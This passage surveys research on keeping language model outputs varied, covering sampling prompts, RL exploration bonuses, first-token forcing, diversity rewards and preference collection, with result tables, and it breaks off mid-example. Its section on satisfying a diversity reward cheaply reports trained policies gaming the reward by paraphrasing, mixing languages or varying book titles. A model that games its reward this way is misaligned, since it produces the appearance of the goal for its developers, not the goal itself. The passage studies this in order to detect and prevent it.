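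Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that asking for all the answers in one reply gave more variety than asking for one or two at a time.

### Which answers the lists leave out

*Verbalized Sampling* measured what share of the known correct answers each method found, using 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state. Each method produced 100 answers per question, and the list methods produced them 20 at a time. On average, answers sampled separately covered 10% of the correct answers, plain lists covered 64%, and lists in which the model also gave each answer a probability covered 67%.

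Of 100 separate answers from Claude 4 Sonnet, 95 were "California", and only one other state appeared. With verbalized sampling, the model produced five lists of 20 answers, which together included 20 different states. California appeared five times, or once per list. If no list repeated a state, all five contained the same 20 states. Five lists of 20 states drawn at random would cover about 46 of the 50.

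When the prompt asked for 20 states, the model kept listing the same 20, and asking again in a fresh conversation added no new states. The model could list the other 30, because in a separate test that asked for all possible answers, its plain list contained each of the 50 states once. A longer list solves the problem for a request with 50 possible answers. But no list can contain all possible stories, and the researchers noticed that quality dropped when they asked for too many answers at once.

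Letting a model see its earlier lists helps, much as it did for separate answers in NoveltyBench. Claude 4 Sonnet's average coverage over the 40 questions rose from 61% to 80% when it wrote its lists within one conversation. The average over all models rose less, from 67% to 71%.

The prompt can also ask for answers whose probability is below a threshold, such as 0.001. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, diversity rose as the threshold fell. A lower threshold may produce less obvious answers, but a joke that the model labels 0.001 may not be that rare under the base model.

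### Whether the stated probabilities are right

*Verbalized Sampling* compared the probabilities that models stated for US states with how often each state appears as an answer in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence was 0.139 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for Claude 4 Sonnet. A list that names every state once, which treats them as equally likely, had a divergence of 0.438.

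The stated probabilities therefore contain some information about which states are mentioned most. But a model could estimate that from what it knows about the states, without access to the probabilities its base model would assign. It has no comparable knowledge of how often a joke or a plot occurs. Even for states, the numbers can be implausible. In the paper's opening example, a list gives California 25%, Alaska 17%, Maine 15%, Vermont 12% and South Dakota 11%, which leaves 20% for the other 45 states, including Texas and New York.

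A simulation of charity appeals gives no evidence that stated probabilities help. Models played people being asked for a donation, and the researchers compared the amounts they gave with those from real participants. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match. The gap averaged 0.390 with one reply per turn. It fell to 0.246 when the model wrote five candidate replies and the program drew one according to the stated probabilities, and to 0.198 when the model chose how many candidates to write and the program picked one at random. The last two versions also differ in the number of candidates, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities.

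*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) offers a more direct test, though on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The researchers described a probability distribution to the model and asked for one draw at a time. For five of the six families of distribution, the model named the family and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. Its draws were still far from the distribution described. For a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, for example, it gave "heads" a probability of 68%.

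Verbalized sampling had the same problem. The probabilities in the model's lists had a median total variation distance of 0.71 from the target, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), even though most prompts stated the correct probabilities. A model that can name a distribution correctly evidently can't always write out its probabilities. Larger models did no better than this one when asked for single draws, but they might write better lists, so the result doesn't show how accurate GPT-4.1's probabilities are.

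### Training a model to draw what it describes

Arabi and colleagues corrected part of this error with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each answer and subtracts the group's average score. Training then makes answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. GRPO doesn't work with a single score for how well the whole group matches the target, because every answer gets the same score and subtracting the average leaves zero.

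Their "witness advantage" gives each answer its own score:

2 × (target probability of the answer − share of the other answers in the group that match it).

Suppose the target is 30% heads, and a group of 11 draws contains nine heads and two tails. For each head, eight of the other ten draws are heads, so its score is 2 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −1. For each tail, one of the other ten is a tail, so its score is 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2. The group average is −0.6, and subtracting it leaves −0.4 for heads and +1.8 for tails. Training makes tails more likely until the shares are close to the target.

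The table shows results on 100 distributions from five families that did not appear in training. The error is the total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Method | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
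| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Training took about an hour on one GPU and removed 36% of the error on these new families and 79% on most of the distributions used in training. A separate run on urn draws and survey opinions removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of those kinds, but lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

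Matching the targets for rare outcomes requires scoring the size of the mismatch as well as its direction. Arabi and colleagues tried a version that scores only whether an answer is too common or too rare in the group. With groups of 64, this version raises an outcome with a target of 0.1% to about 1.1%, because a single appearance among the other 63 draws already counts as too frequent. On distributions with many rare outcomes, the final error was 0.60 with this version and 0.10 with the full one.

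Both versions still score only the outcomes the model draws, so they seldom score a very rare one. The method also needs a target distribution over a finite set of outcomes. Preference learning has no such target for ideas, because its purpose is to find out which ideas people prefer.

### Choosing a strategy before acting

A model can also propose an approach in plain language before carrying it out. PlanSearch, a code-generation method from 2024, has a model write observations about a programming problem, combine them into plans and turn the plans into programs. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning for agents, which are models that complete a task through a series of actions.

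Their method changes how the policy samples during training in three ways:

1. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy that describes what to do next.
2. The sampler uses a high temperature for the strategy and a lower one for everything after it.
3. After a failed attempt, some later prompts include the failed strategy and ask the model to criticise it and propose a different one. Some prompts include a successful strategy as inspiration.

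When the model writes its strategy in a separate, known place, the sampler can vary the strategy without disrupting the tokens that carry it out. In one phone task, the agent had to open a menu to change a file's extension from ".md" to ".txt". Sixteen ordinary samples tapped slightly different points on the file name. When the samples followed different strategies, the taps spread over the dialogue box, and one opened the menu.

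Szot and colleagues tested the method on programming problems, phone apps (AndroidWorld), household tasks described in text (Language Rearrangement) and tasks that require calls to several apps (AppWorld). They trained Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters. The main baseline, GRPO, also used the strategy prompt, so the difference in results comes from the two temperatures and the reflection on earlier attempts. The table gives success rates on tasks not used in training.

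| Environment | Before training | GRPO | Strategy-Guided Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| AndroidWorld | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Language Rearrangement | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| AppWorld | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

These gains are much larger than those from the optimism bonuses, though the tasks are different. The method also did better than a bonus for uncertain token choices and, on programming, than a reward for unfamiliar outputs. Both the bonus and the reward made the policy's tokens more random, but neither helped it solve more problems than the starting model could with enough attempts.

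Strategy-Guided Exploration did pass that limit on programming. The starting model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best baseline reached a success rate of 64% per attempt, and the new method reached 73%. The new method must therefore have solved at least some problems that the starting model missed in all 2,048 attempts, amounting to at least 4% of the training set. It also passed the limit on household tasks, but its single-attempt success rate stayed below the limit in AndroidWorld and AppWorld.

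This is some of the best evidence that structured exploration can find answers that repeated sampling misses, but it doesn't prove that the starting model couldn't produce them. The 2,048 attempts were independent, so none could use information from earlier failures. The model might have solved some of the problems with that information in its prompt.

Both additions helped. On 144 problems that a Qwen3 model had failed in all of 256 attempts, using one temperature for all tokens, whether high or low, gave worse results. Removing the failed strategies from later prompts hurt results more than removing the successful ones. The method barely helped a model with 600 million parameters, which solved almost nothing with or without it.

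In all four environments, a program checks whether the attempt succeeded, and on programming problems the model also sees which tests failed. A request for a story has no such check. A rater's rejection could serve instead, but it would give the model much less information about what to try next.

### Choosing among listed actions

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) combines a list of actions with a rule for choosing from it, without training the model. At each step of a task, the model first decides whether to explore. If it does, it lists 20 possible actions in one reply, and the program removes any already tried in the same situation. Each remaining action gets a score s, which is higher when the average log-probability of its tokens is high and lower when the log-probabilities are uneven, because uneven values often indicate a garbled action. The program then picks an action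 with probability proportional to e^(λs).

Suppose three actions score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. At λ = 0 all three are equally likely, while at λ = 5 their probabilities are 79%, 18% and 4%. The model chooses λ itself at each step. Unlike temperature, λ acts on whole actions, so exploring more doesn't introduce random tokens.

The main tests used text adventure games from the TALES benchmark. For each model, the table compares DORA's score with that of the best of five prompting methods, both as percentages of the maximum score.

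| Model | TextWorld, best other | TextWorld, DORA | ScienceWorld, best other | ScienceWorld, DORA | Jericho, best other | Jericho, DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.4 | 45.4 | 13.5 | 19.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1 | 50.2 | 15.9 | 16.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 62.3 | 74.3 | 26.7 | 32.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.0 | 71.1 | 54.4 | 63.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

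DORA scored higher than the other methods in TextWorld and ScienceWorld with every model, but it fell behind in Jericho, where the games are long and every method did poorly. Raising the temperature was not an effective substitute for DORA. In a separate TextWorld test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.4 at temperature 0, 14.3 at 1 and 0 at 1.5, where many of its actions were invalid.

In TextWorld, Llama 3.1 8B also repeated an action in the same situation far less often with DORA (185 times) than with any of the prompting methods (more than 600 times each). Much of this reduction follows directly from the filter, which removes repeated actions whenever the model explores.

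When the program picked at random from the same lists, Llama 3.1 8B did worse than with a plain prompt. The lists must have contained many poor actions, and much of the benefit came from using the score to choose among them. The score favours actions to which the model already assigns high probability. Choosing by score therefore helps to avoid nonsense in a game, but it would tend to discard unfamiliar ideas that one might want to show raters.

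DORA had a smaller advantage in a simpler test. Llama 3.1 8B had 500 chances to press one of five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and the others 40%. At temperatures up to 1, the model settled early on one button and pressed the best one only 10% to 13% of the time. DORA, with a λ that rose on a fixed schedule, pressed the best button 70% of the time, but ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.5 reached 68%. UCB, a classical algorithm that gives a bonus to options it has tried less often, reached 82%.

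### Ideas from outside the model

In all these methods, the model uses the same weights to write the alternatives, and often to judge them, as it uses to produce the repetitive answers. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a training method for more varied output, points out that a model can lose diversity in its learned weights as well as in decoding. A different prompt can still bring out ideas that are unlikely under the original one, as the lists of states show. But if an idea is also rare when the model writes lists and strategies, the model needs outside input to propose it.

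Strategy-Guided Exploration gets such reasons from the environment, since a failed test rules out an approach that the model might otherwise keep proposing. People are another possible source, but these experiments didn't give a model human suggestions or ideas from retrieved documents.

Liu and colleagues asked 18 open-weight models to list as many valid answers as possible to each of 1,000 NoveltyBench prompts taken from real conversations. They kept 50 answers per prompt and measured "diversity coverage", the total quality of the distinct answers as a share of what 50 different, perfect answers would score. The best single model reached 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each prompt in hindsight raised this to 33.0%, so a model that gives a poor list for one prompt may give the best list for another.

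Using this in practice requires predicting which model will do best. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to do this from the prompt, and its choices reached 26.3%, about a quarter of the possible gain. Splitting the 50 answers between the two best models overall gave 25.6%, but that figure covers all the prompts, while the classifier's covers only a test set. The best single model was the smallest OLMo 2, with one billion parameters. On the test prompts, it gave nearly 43 distinct answers out of 50, but their average quality was only 2.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for the lists chosen in hindsight.

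## Training experiments that reward or force varied answers

A request for a list or a strategy works only while it is in the prompt, but training can change what the policy writes without such a request. Most of these training experiments use mathematics or code, where a program can check whether an unusual answer is correct.

### How a reward for correctness narrows the answers

Rewarding all correct solutions equally still reinforces most strongly the ones that the policy already writes most often. Suppose a policy solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time, solves it with a diagram 6% of the time, and otherwise fails. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.66, and every correct answer earns 0.34 more than that. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each approach, an average update raises the algebra score by 0.204 units and the diagram score by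 only 0.0204, because the policy uses algebra ten times as often. A strong KL penalty would limit this effect, since the optimal policy under such a penalty keeps the original ratio between equally good answers, but the experiments below mostly use a very weak penalty or none.

GRPO makes no such update when every answer in a group is wrong, since they all earn the same reward, so the policy might keep its original variety on problems it has not yet solved. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) tested this in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* by comparing how many different answers a policy wrote over the whole of training with how many appeared in the same number of samples from the starting model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems.

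The model being trained solved problems faster at first, but the starting model had solved more of them by the end. The trained model also gave fewer different final answers to problems it had never solved. Song and colleagues conclude that when training narrows the range of answers to solved problems, it also narrows the range for unsolved ones, because the same weights produce both. In online preference learning, training on comparisons for some prompts could likewise reduce the variety of candidate answers for prompts that no rater has seen yet.

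### Bonuses for rare final answers

The optimism bonuses for preference learning act on the probabilities of whole answers. Song and colleagues instead count final answers, which is practical because even a large sample averaged fewer than 50 different ones per problem. Their basic bonus is 1/√N, capped at 1, where N is the number of times the policy has given that answer to the problem. It falls to 0.5 after four appearances and 0.1 after a hundred.

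A policy could earn this bonus by following its usual reasoning with a rare number as the final answer. To prevent that, the update skips the final answer's tokens and changes only the probability of the reasoning.

The basic bonus helped the policy solve more training problems, but it did not consistently improve test results. One likely reason is that a wrong answer stays wrong, so there is little point in rewarding a second or third visit. Two other versions did better:

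- The historical version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gains if it has appeared fewer than four times and loses if it has appeared more often.
- The batch version ignores the past and penalises repetition within the current group. If five of eight answers are "12", two are "15" and one is "20", the penalties are 0.5, 0.125 and 0, before a small weight scales them down.

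The historical version used a constant of 1 on the easier problems, so it could not raise any answer's reward. The batch version also only penalises answers, and a variant that rewarded unique answers brought no meaningful improvement. Discouraging repetition therefore seems to have worked better than rewarding novelty.

The historical version raised pass@1 at the best checkpoint by 1.0 to 2.5 points over ordinary training. The table shows how well the batch version preserved pass@32, averaged over four sets of test problems.

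| Model and training problems | Ordinary, best checkpoint | Batch, best checkpoint | Ordinary, final | Batch, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier | 46.5% | 46.7% | 39.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama, harder | 47.4% | 46.9% | 36.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, easier | 63.4% | 62.9% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, harder | 62.7% | 63.1% | 58.0% | 59.4% |

By the end of training, the batch version was ahead in all four cases, but at the best checkpoint the two methods scored within half a point of each other. For pass@32, stopping ordinary training at the right time would have helped more than the penalty did. The penalty matters more in an online loop that has to keep running.

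The batch version's extra variety also appeared only on unsolved problems. For these, groups of eight answers averaged 5.4 different final answers, compared with 4.8 under ordinary training. For solved problems, the average was 2.3 under both. Variety makes sense on unsolved problems, but the count doesn't show whether the policy tried new methods or just made different mistakes.

Grouping reasoning by its final answer doesn't guarantee an efficient search. Song and colleagues prove this for a simplified problem with K lines of reasoning, of which s lead to the best of m possible answers. If trying one line teaches the learner nothing about the others, finding the best answer can take on the order of K/s attempts. If seeing an answer once reveals every line that leads to it, the learner needs at most m attempts to see every answer. With 50 answers and one good line in a million, the first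 case can take on the order of a million attempts, and the second takes at most 50. A real model generalises to some extent, but the theorem doesn't establish how much.

### Whether training finds new solutions

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find, an effect researchers call sharpening. Their evidence was that trained models beat their base models on pass@k when k is small but fall behind when k is large.

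An invented example with 100 problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves each problem 5% of the time, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. Training raises the success rate to 90% on 60 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40. Pass@1 rises to 54%, but pass@256 falls to 60%.

The training counts of Song and colleagues support this view, since repeated sampling from the starting model eventually solved more problems than training did. They also trained Llama on 996 problems that the starting model had failed in all of 512 attempts. Their exploration methods solved more of these than ordinary training did, and by a larger margin than on the other problems. But these problems were not necessarily beyond the starting model, since a problem it solves once in 5,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of going unsolved in 512. Training on them brought no meaningful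 gain on the test sets.

Other researchers dispute how general the finding is. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer training with periodic resets of the reference policy can raise pass@k above the base model's. Strategy-Guided Exploration passed the limit of 2,048 independent attempts on programming problems. The decline at large k therefore depends on the training method.

A high pass@k also doesn't prove that a base model can reason its way to an answer. Answers in the AIME contests are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Some of a base model's lead at large k may come from lucky guesses. A trained model that repeats one wrong answer has fewer chances to guess correctly, even if it hasn't lost any real ability. Checking the reasoning as well as the number would distinguish lucky guesses from solved problems.

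The dispute is partly about what counts as new. No number of failed attempts can show that a model gives a solution zero probability, so "new" has to mean "too rare to find with a given number of draws". That is the meaning that matters for preference learning. If training raises a good mode from 0.01% to 1%, finding it takes about a hundredth as many draws. Raters can then judge it, whether or not the change is called sharpening. But the same training does harm if it makes other good modes rarer.

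### Novelty scores from hidden states

Counting final answers works only when answers fall into a small number of groups. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. Its method, RepExp, averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens in an answer, compresses the result to 512 numbers, and subtracts the average over the pool of answers to get a vector h for each answer.

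The novelty of an answer, given the answers already chosen, is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + (the sum of h_j h_jᵀ over the chosen answers).

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. The score is high when h points in a direction that the chosen answers have not covered.

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, λ = 1, and the first chosen answer has the vector (3, 0). Σ then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Another answer at (3, 0) has a novelty of 9/10 = 0.9, while one at (0, 3) has a novelty of 9. RepExp picks the answer at (0, 3), updates Σ, and repeats. Its selection rule is a simplified version of the one SpannerSampling uses to decide which pairs to label.

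Tuyls and colleagues first tested the score without training. For most tasks, a model wrote 6,400 answers per problem, and RepExp chose which to send to the checker. They counted the checks needed to find a correct answer. Random selection from a pool of N answers, c of them correct, takes (N + 1)/(c + 1) checks on average, or about 100 for a pool of 6,400 with 63 correct answers.

For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved this number by about 50% or more on four of five tasks: two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), Python programming, and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. The gains were largest on the hardest problems. On the hardest Game of 24 puzzles, Phi-4 needed about a third as many checks with RepExp as with random selection.

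The method needs fewer checks but still has to generate the whole pool, so it doesn't save computation. It can be worthwhile when a person does the checking. In a test with protein sequences, the average number of checks fell from 240 to 6.7. Real checks of proteins require laboratory work, but this test used automatic plausibility scores, so it doesn't show that the selected proteins would work.

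Weak models such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct gained nothing from RepExp or got worse, perhaps because their hidden states contain less information about how answers differ. RepExp was also far less efficient than random selection on a pool of answers that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had generated at temperature 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look novel. This is plausible because an answer far from the average has a long vector, and novelty in the formula grows with the square of that length. With a min-p cut-off at the same temperature, RepExp was about three times as efficient as random selection, which also suggests that incoherent answers were the problem.

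### Training with the novelty score

In training, Tuyls and colleagues added the novelty score, multiplied by 0.01, to the reward for correctness. The score compares each answer only with the others in its group of eight, so it doesn't reward the policy for avoiding answers from earlier rounds.

They gave no bonus when all eight answers were wrong, because giving one made results worse. The way GRPO scales rewards may explain this. Standard GRPO divides each answer's score by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If all the answers are wrong, their scores differ only because of the bonus, and the division cancels the factor of 0.01. Training would then push towards the most unusual wrong answers as strongly as it normally pushes towards correct ones.

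Leaving the bonus out avoids that problem but removes the incentive to explore where the policy has found no solution. Song and colleagues instead kept the bonus when every answer was wrong and switched it off when every answer was correct.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and drew 256 answers per test problem. The table shows how many answers each rival method needed to match RepExp at large k, as a multiple of the number RepExp needed. The "Unlikeliness" method gives extra reward to correct answers to which the policy assigns low probability.

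| Test problems | GRPO | Unlikeliness |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| GSM8K | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

RepExp also kept pass@k at or above the starting model's for large k, where plain GRPO fell below it. But its pass@k was slightly lower in some comparisons at small k, and each training step took about 1.37 times as long as in plain GRPO.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The unlikeliness baseline lacked several changes that its inventors used to protect pass@k, including a stronger KL penalty. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and they were used both to choose the checkpoint and to test it.

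Answers from the RepExp policy had lower average log-likelihood under the starting model than answers from GRPO, which is further evidence of discovery. But unusual wording also lowers likelihood, so this doesn't show that the solutions used new methods. The improvement in pass@256 is stronger evidence, because a change of wording alone would not solve more problems.

### Forcing a different first token

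A simpler approach makes the policy begin its answers differently. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, found that models nearly always open with one of a few words, even though others work almost as well. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers GSM8K problems, its most likely first token has an average probability of 65%, and the twentieth has 0.0013%. The model solved 87.7% of the problems when forced to start with the most likely token and 85.4% when forced to start with the twentieth. The twentieth token might be "Initially", which leads naturally into a solution.

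Their method, REFT, changes only how training starts each answer:

1. It lists the 20 most likely first tokens for the prompt.
2. It picks four of them at random, with equal chances.
3. The policy completes an equal number of answers from each, so a group of eight has two per token.
4. Scoring and updates proceed as usual.

Under ordinary sampling, the twentieth most likely token appears in about one in 10,000 groups of eight answers. Raising the temperature to 2 increases that to 1.4% of groups but also changes how every later token is sampled. With REFT, the token appears in 20% of groups, and the rest of the answer is sampled from the model's usual distribution.

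| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, with REFT | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, with REFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.9% | 32.1% | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.0% | 18.0% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.6% | 43.8% | 69.0% | 71.5% |

These averages give equal weight to four benchmarks of very different sizes. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the 6.2-point gain in pass@1 amounts to solving eight more problems on MATH-500 and eight more on the three small contest sets combined. Still, the gains recur across models and, according to Kim and No, across three training seeds.

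Plain GRPO also raised pass@64 above the starting model's in all three cases. The decline that Yue and colleagues described therefore didn't appear in this experiment, though the pass@k curves might still cross at a larger k.

To see why the first token matters, Kim and No applied the same procedure at other positions. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, plain GRPO reached a pass@1 of 84.5% and REFT reached 86.3%. Varying the second token instead gave 85.3%, and varying the most uncertain of the first 64 tokens gave 85.4%. With ordinary sampling, leaving the first token out of the update hardly changed the result, so most of the benefit seems to come from the answers that follow unusual openings.

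Those answers also varied more in meaning, according to an embedding measure applied after removing the first token, though style can still affect that measure. An unusual opening also doesn't guarantee a new idea, as seen in the very short stories that Banayeeanzade and colleagues generated.

### Preference pairs that favour rare answers

Training can also promote variety through the choice of which answers to compare. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies DPO to pairs in which the preferred answer is rare and high-quality and the rejected answer is common and low-quality.

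Suppose a model writes 16 metaphors for time. Thirteen compare it to a river, with quality scores from 6 to 8, two compare it to a thief and score 7, and one compares it to soup and scores 6.5. Pairing the best answer with the worst would pair two river metaphors, which teaches the policy to write better river metaphors. With a quality threshold of 6.4, DivPO instead prefers the soup metaphor to a river metaphor that scored 6, so training moves probability from rivers to soup. The preferred answer is always above the threshold and the rejected one below it, so the preferred answer always has the higher quality score.

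DivPO chooses from answers the model has already sampled, so it can keep rare ones from disappearing but does little to find ones that sampling misses.

### Mixing weights with an earlier checkpoint

Another way to preserve variety is to combine a trained model with an earlier version of itself. Each weight in the new model is a weighted average,

w = a × (weight after training) + (1 − a) × (weight at an early checkpoint),

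where a lies between 0 and 1. Dang and colleagues reported in 2025 that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems raised pass@1 while lowering pass@k, and that this averaging recovered most of the lost pass@k and improved pass@1 as well.

Pass@k depends on how success is spread over problems. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%, while one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has 50% on both. Mixing in an earlier checkpoint can make the later model less certain on problems where it keeps repeating a mistake.

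Averaging two models' weights differs from picking one of the models at random for each answer, which could never raise pass@1 above that of the better model. Averaging works only if the weights are compatible, as weights from two points in one training run often are. The evidence comes from problems with checkable answers. In preference learning, the method could bring back ideas that an early checkpoint still produced, but it doesn't search for ideas that both checkpoints rarely produce.

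### Numbered roles for open-ended answers

For stories, advice and research ideas, no program can confirm that an unusual answer is good. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method for such tasks. MoDA adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the system prompt, and the policy learns to give different answers for different role numbers. The paper's "modes" are these role labels in the prompt, not groups of answers with the same meaning.

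In each training step, six roles answer the same prompt, and each answer earns a reward with three parts:

- The first part is a quality score from a reward model.
- The second is a diversity reward, which the answer receives only if its quality passes a threshold.
- The third is a set of penalties for excessive length, for switching to another language, and for broken formatting or mentioning the role.

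Each answer's diversity reward is half its cosine distance to the most similar of the other five answers. Using only the closest answer prevents one outlier from raising the rewards of the rest. If five answers are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.95 to each other and the sixth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them, the sixth gets 0.4 and the others get 0.025.

The threshold is the lowest score among five answers from the starting model, plus a constant times the gap between their highest and average scores. If the lowest score is 2, the average 5 and the highest 7, a constant of 0.5 gives a threshold of 3. An answer well below the starting model's average can therefore still earn the diversity reward, although its quality score will be lower.

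The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with MoDA and compared it with DivPO and DARLING, a method that multiplies quality by diversity. In the table, distance is the average cosine distance between answers. In PreScience, the model is given earlier research and must write the title and abstract of a future paper. The first four rows are for models that answer without written reasoning.

| Model | Infinity-Chat, distance | NoveltyBench, distance | NoveltyBench, quality | PreScience, distance | PreScience, quality |
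|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.132 | 0.224 | 4.58 | 0.155 | 4.25 |
| DARLING | 0.203 | 0.281 | 5.24 | 0.541 | 2.33 |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.380 | 4.87 | 0.233 | 3.96 |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 0.470 | 5.47 | 0.176 | 3.96 |
| Starting model, reasoning | 0.136 | 0.258 | 4.90 | 0.136 | 3.79 |
| MoDA, reasoning | 0.909 | 0.800 | 3.39 | 0.194 | 3.68 |

Without reasoning, MoDA improved both distance and quality on NoveltyBench. On PreScience it added little variety and lost some quality. MoDA's distance was 77% higher than that of the untrained model with the same role prompts, so the prompts alone don't explain the whole effect.

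The version with reasoning is less convincing. A distance of 0.909 means an average similarity of 0.09, and Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.11 between answers to entirely different questions. The embedding models differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but answers this far apart may no longer address the same question. The drop in NoveltyBench quality from 4.90 to 3.39 is consistent with this.

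For Infinity-Chat, *Forty Shades of Blue* reports no quality score for the varied answers the model wrote with roles. It instead reports accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which the model answered without a role. When the model answered without reasoning, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, so its ordinary behaviour did not suffer.

### Satisfying a diversity reward cheaply

A policy learns whatever raises its reward most easily, and rewording an answer is usually easier than finding a new idea. Suppose the reward is quality plus distance, and the usual answer has a quality of 0.8. A paraphrase of equal quality with a distance of 0.15 earns 0.95. A new idea at the same distance earns only 0.85 if the policy executes it less well, at a quality of 0.7. Embedding distances can make this worse because they may depend more on wording than on substance, as they did for the edited GSM8K solutions.

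In the MoDA experiments, a version that rewarded only diversity gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy on the standard benchmarks collapsed when the model answered in a role. Adding quality and diversity without a threshold gave modest variety at a low diversity weight and damaged accuracy at higher ones. The policy also sometimes mixed languages, which made its answers look more varied. The researchers added the language penalty to prevent this, but such penalties only block tricks that someone has already noticed.

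A measure that training did not optimise can help to reveal gaming of the reward. MoDA without reasoning raised cosine distance on Infinity-Chat by 265%, but the score from a separate classifier, trained to judge whether one answer implies another, rose only 18%. The two scales are not directly comparable, so the gap doesn't prove that most of the variety is superficial, but it does make the 265% a poor estimate of how many more ideas the model offers.

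The variety in individual answers is real in some cases and doubtful in others. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the MoDA model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the starting model. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The policy seems to have found these four by varying a title, and some are weak answers to a question about top book lists.

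Some methods for checkable tasks would carry over to open-ended ones better than others. A story has no final answer to count, and the policy could exploit a classifier that groups stories by idea. Tuyls and colleagues can score the novelty of any text, but they list exploration without a checker as an open problem, along with the reward hacking it encourages. REFT has no diversity score to exploit, so it could supply candidates for human comparison without that risk. But its tests cover only mathematics and code, and a forced opening that doesn't harm a calculation might make a story or a piece of advice worse.

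A quality threshold can also exclude the answers that exploration is meant to find. If the reward model scores a good but unfamiliar answer too low, MoDA withholds the diversity reward and DivPO may not select the answer as preferred. More training with the same reward model cannot correct that error, but a person comparing the answer with a familiar one could.

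## Experiments on collecting preferences from varied candidates

A rater can correct a reward model's mistake about an unfamiliar answer only if that answer appears in a comparison. The answers that appear depend on the generator, which writes the candidates, and on the rule that picks two of them. Most experiments on preference collection have compared selection rules using the same generator, so they can't show whether more varied candidates make labels more useful. A few recent experiments have also changed the generator.

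### Choosing among one model's samples

In the experiment that began this line of work, Dwaracherla and colleagues gave every active selection rule a pool of 100 plain samples from Gemini Nano. The prompts came from Anthropic's published set of requests for help. The researchers updated the reward model after each batch of 32 comparisons but never updated Gemini Nano. To measure progress, they used the reward model to pick the best of 100 new samples and calculated how often the rater would prefer that sample to a single plain one.

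Each of the ten networks in the reward model had two layers of 128 units, and a penalty kept each one close to its own random starting weights so that the networks didn't all become alike.

For each prompt, infomax draws a network from the ensemble 30 times and sends the rater the pair of answers whose predicted outcome varies most across the draws. Double Thompson sampling draws two networks at random and sends the answer each one scores highest. If both networks score the same answer highest, it redraws the second network up to 30 times, and if the answers still match, it picks the second answer at random.

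An invented example shows how the two rules can differ. Four reward models score four answers:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Reward models 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 | −4 | 0 |

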